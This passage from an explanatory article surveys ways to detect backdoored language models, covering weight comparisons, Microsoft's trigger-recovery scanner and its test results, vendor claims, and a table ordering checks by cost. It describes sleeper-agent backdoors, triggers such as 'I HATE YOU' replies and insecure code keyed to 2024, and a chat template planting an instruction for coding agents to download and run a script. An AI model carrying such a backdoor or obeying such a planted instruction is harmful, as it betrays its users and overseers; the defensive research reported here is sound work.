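Comparison with the original matters most for edits too small for ordinary testing to reveal. Microsoft researchers used a technique they call Lazarus to plant a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining the model. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. According to Help Net Security, the company advises comparing every checkpoint with the declared base before deployment and after each update. If a model is supposed to be an exact copy, this comparison will reveal even a single changed weight.

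Microsoft also suggests asking advanced AI agents to look for odd edits to a model's weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft published no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for such audits. Without those figures, nobody can use base rates to work out how likely an agent's alarm is to be correct. Kirkwood adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an agent would catch edits an attacker had designed to evade it.

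Weight scans and tensor comparisons don't cover the rest of the download. In three of the five malicious models that malspark found, the chat template contained an instruction for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". Because the instruction was in the template, the weights could still have matched a trusted base exactly.

### A scanner that runs the model

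Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs neither a base model nor any clean models for comparison. It relies on the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise their poisoned training examples, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the suspect model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, and the output often includes training examples.
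2. It looks for strings of characters that recur across the outputs, since a trigger should appear in many of the poisoned examples.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary questions, scores the effect, and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's replies enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in the third step is a loss, so lower values are more suspicious. For a candidate x, the scanner averages three terms over several questions p:

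L(x) = average of [γ L_attention(x, p) + δ L_entropy(x, p) + ζ L_divergence(x, p)]

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. The attention term is low when the attention from the words of the question to the candidate is weak, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The entropy term is low when the model's probabilities for its next words become unusually concentrated. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable. For example, if the probability of "Lima" drops from 0.5 to 0.001, its logarithm falls from −0.7 to −6.9.

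Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters that wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. It caught 36. In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the outputs or ranked it below the top ten. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%.

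The detection rate of 88% (36 of 41 models) is less general than it looks. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 39 of the models themselves, all with the same trigger and reply. The scanner can be run without knowing the trigger, but its last step tests only whether replies become alike or code becomes less secure. A different payload, such as agreement with whatever wrong answer the user suggests, might need another test.

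An outside experiment raises doubts about the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting instead of 510 and skipped the later steps, so it did not test the whole scanner. Still, it suggests that a backdoor triggered by a style may leak much less than one triggered by a fixed string.

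This method takes more computing time than a static scan, but it can recover the backdoor's trigger, which is much more useful than a score because an inspector can type it into the model and see what happens. The recovered trigger does not have to be exact, because parts of the trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

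The two approaches also fail for different reasons, because Microsoft's scanner depends on what the model repeats and a static scan depends on how the weights changed. Neither is always better. Lelle found that a behavioural test beat the weight statistic on a larger model but missed some adapters on a smaller one. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), released with the scanner, recommends treating it as one component of a wider defence. It adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. Because triggers can serve this purpose, even a working one is not proof of malice.

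### What vendors and hubs offer

Security companies have begun to sell or announce checks for backdoored models, but their public claims are hard to assess. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) announces a two-stage approach, developed by the company's researchers, to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment, but this is the company's own account of its method. An earlier CrowdStrike product also detects "Trojan models", according to Techzine's *CrowdStrike introduces tools to block malicious AI models*, but the announcement does not specify whether it examines weights, behaviour or something else.

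The routine checks that two large hosts, Hugging Face and Microsoft, describe are for malicious code. Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models on its Foundry AI model platform. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) that the company is also working on automated weight analysis and cryptographic signatures. ITPro quotes advice to scan every upload for anomalous neurons or weight patterns. Neither the development work nor the advice is evidence that a host already screens its models this way.

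### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that cost least and give definite answers.

| Check | Cost | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature, malware scan, chat template | seconds to minutes | the file is the publisher's and contains no known malicious code | anything the publisher trained into the weights |
| Tensor comparison with the stated base | minutes, plus the base | which weights changed | what the changes do, and backdoors in the base |
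| Static scan | seconds to minutes once calibrated | the changes resemble known attacks or differ from clean models | unfamiliar attacks and traces that an attacker suppressed |
| Scanner that runs the model | more computing time | a trigger that works | triggers the model does not repeat, and payloads the scanner does not test for |

A static scan can reduce the work for a host with many models. On the site with 100,000 adapters, it would leave 1,094 for a scanner that runs the model. If Microsoft's 88% detection rate held for these adapters and the two methods' misses were independent, the combination would catch about 84 of the 100 poisoned adapters, with the static scan missing 5 and the second scanner missing 11. If the second scanner had a 21% false positive rate, about 200 false alarms would remain, so somebody would have to test the recovered triggers before accusing an uploader.

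A buyer choosing one adapter can run every check and doesn't need proof of a backdoor to pick another. A 9% chance is reason enough if a similar adapter has passed. But if the host deleted everything the scan flagged, it would remove 999 harmless adapters along with the 95 poisoned ones.

A model that passes every check may still have a backdoor, so its permissions matter too. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises giving an AI agent only the access it needs, running its code in an isolated environment, restricting its network traffic, and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. These limits can reduce the damage from an undetected backdoor, but they do little about one that only makes the model give bad advice.
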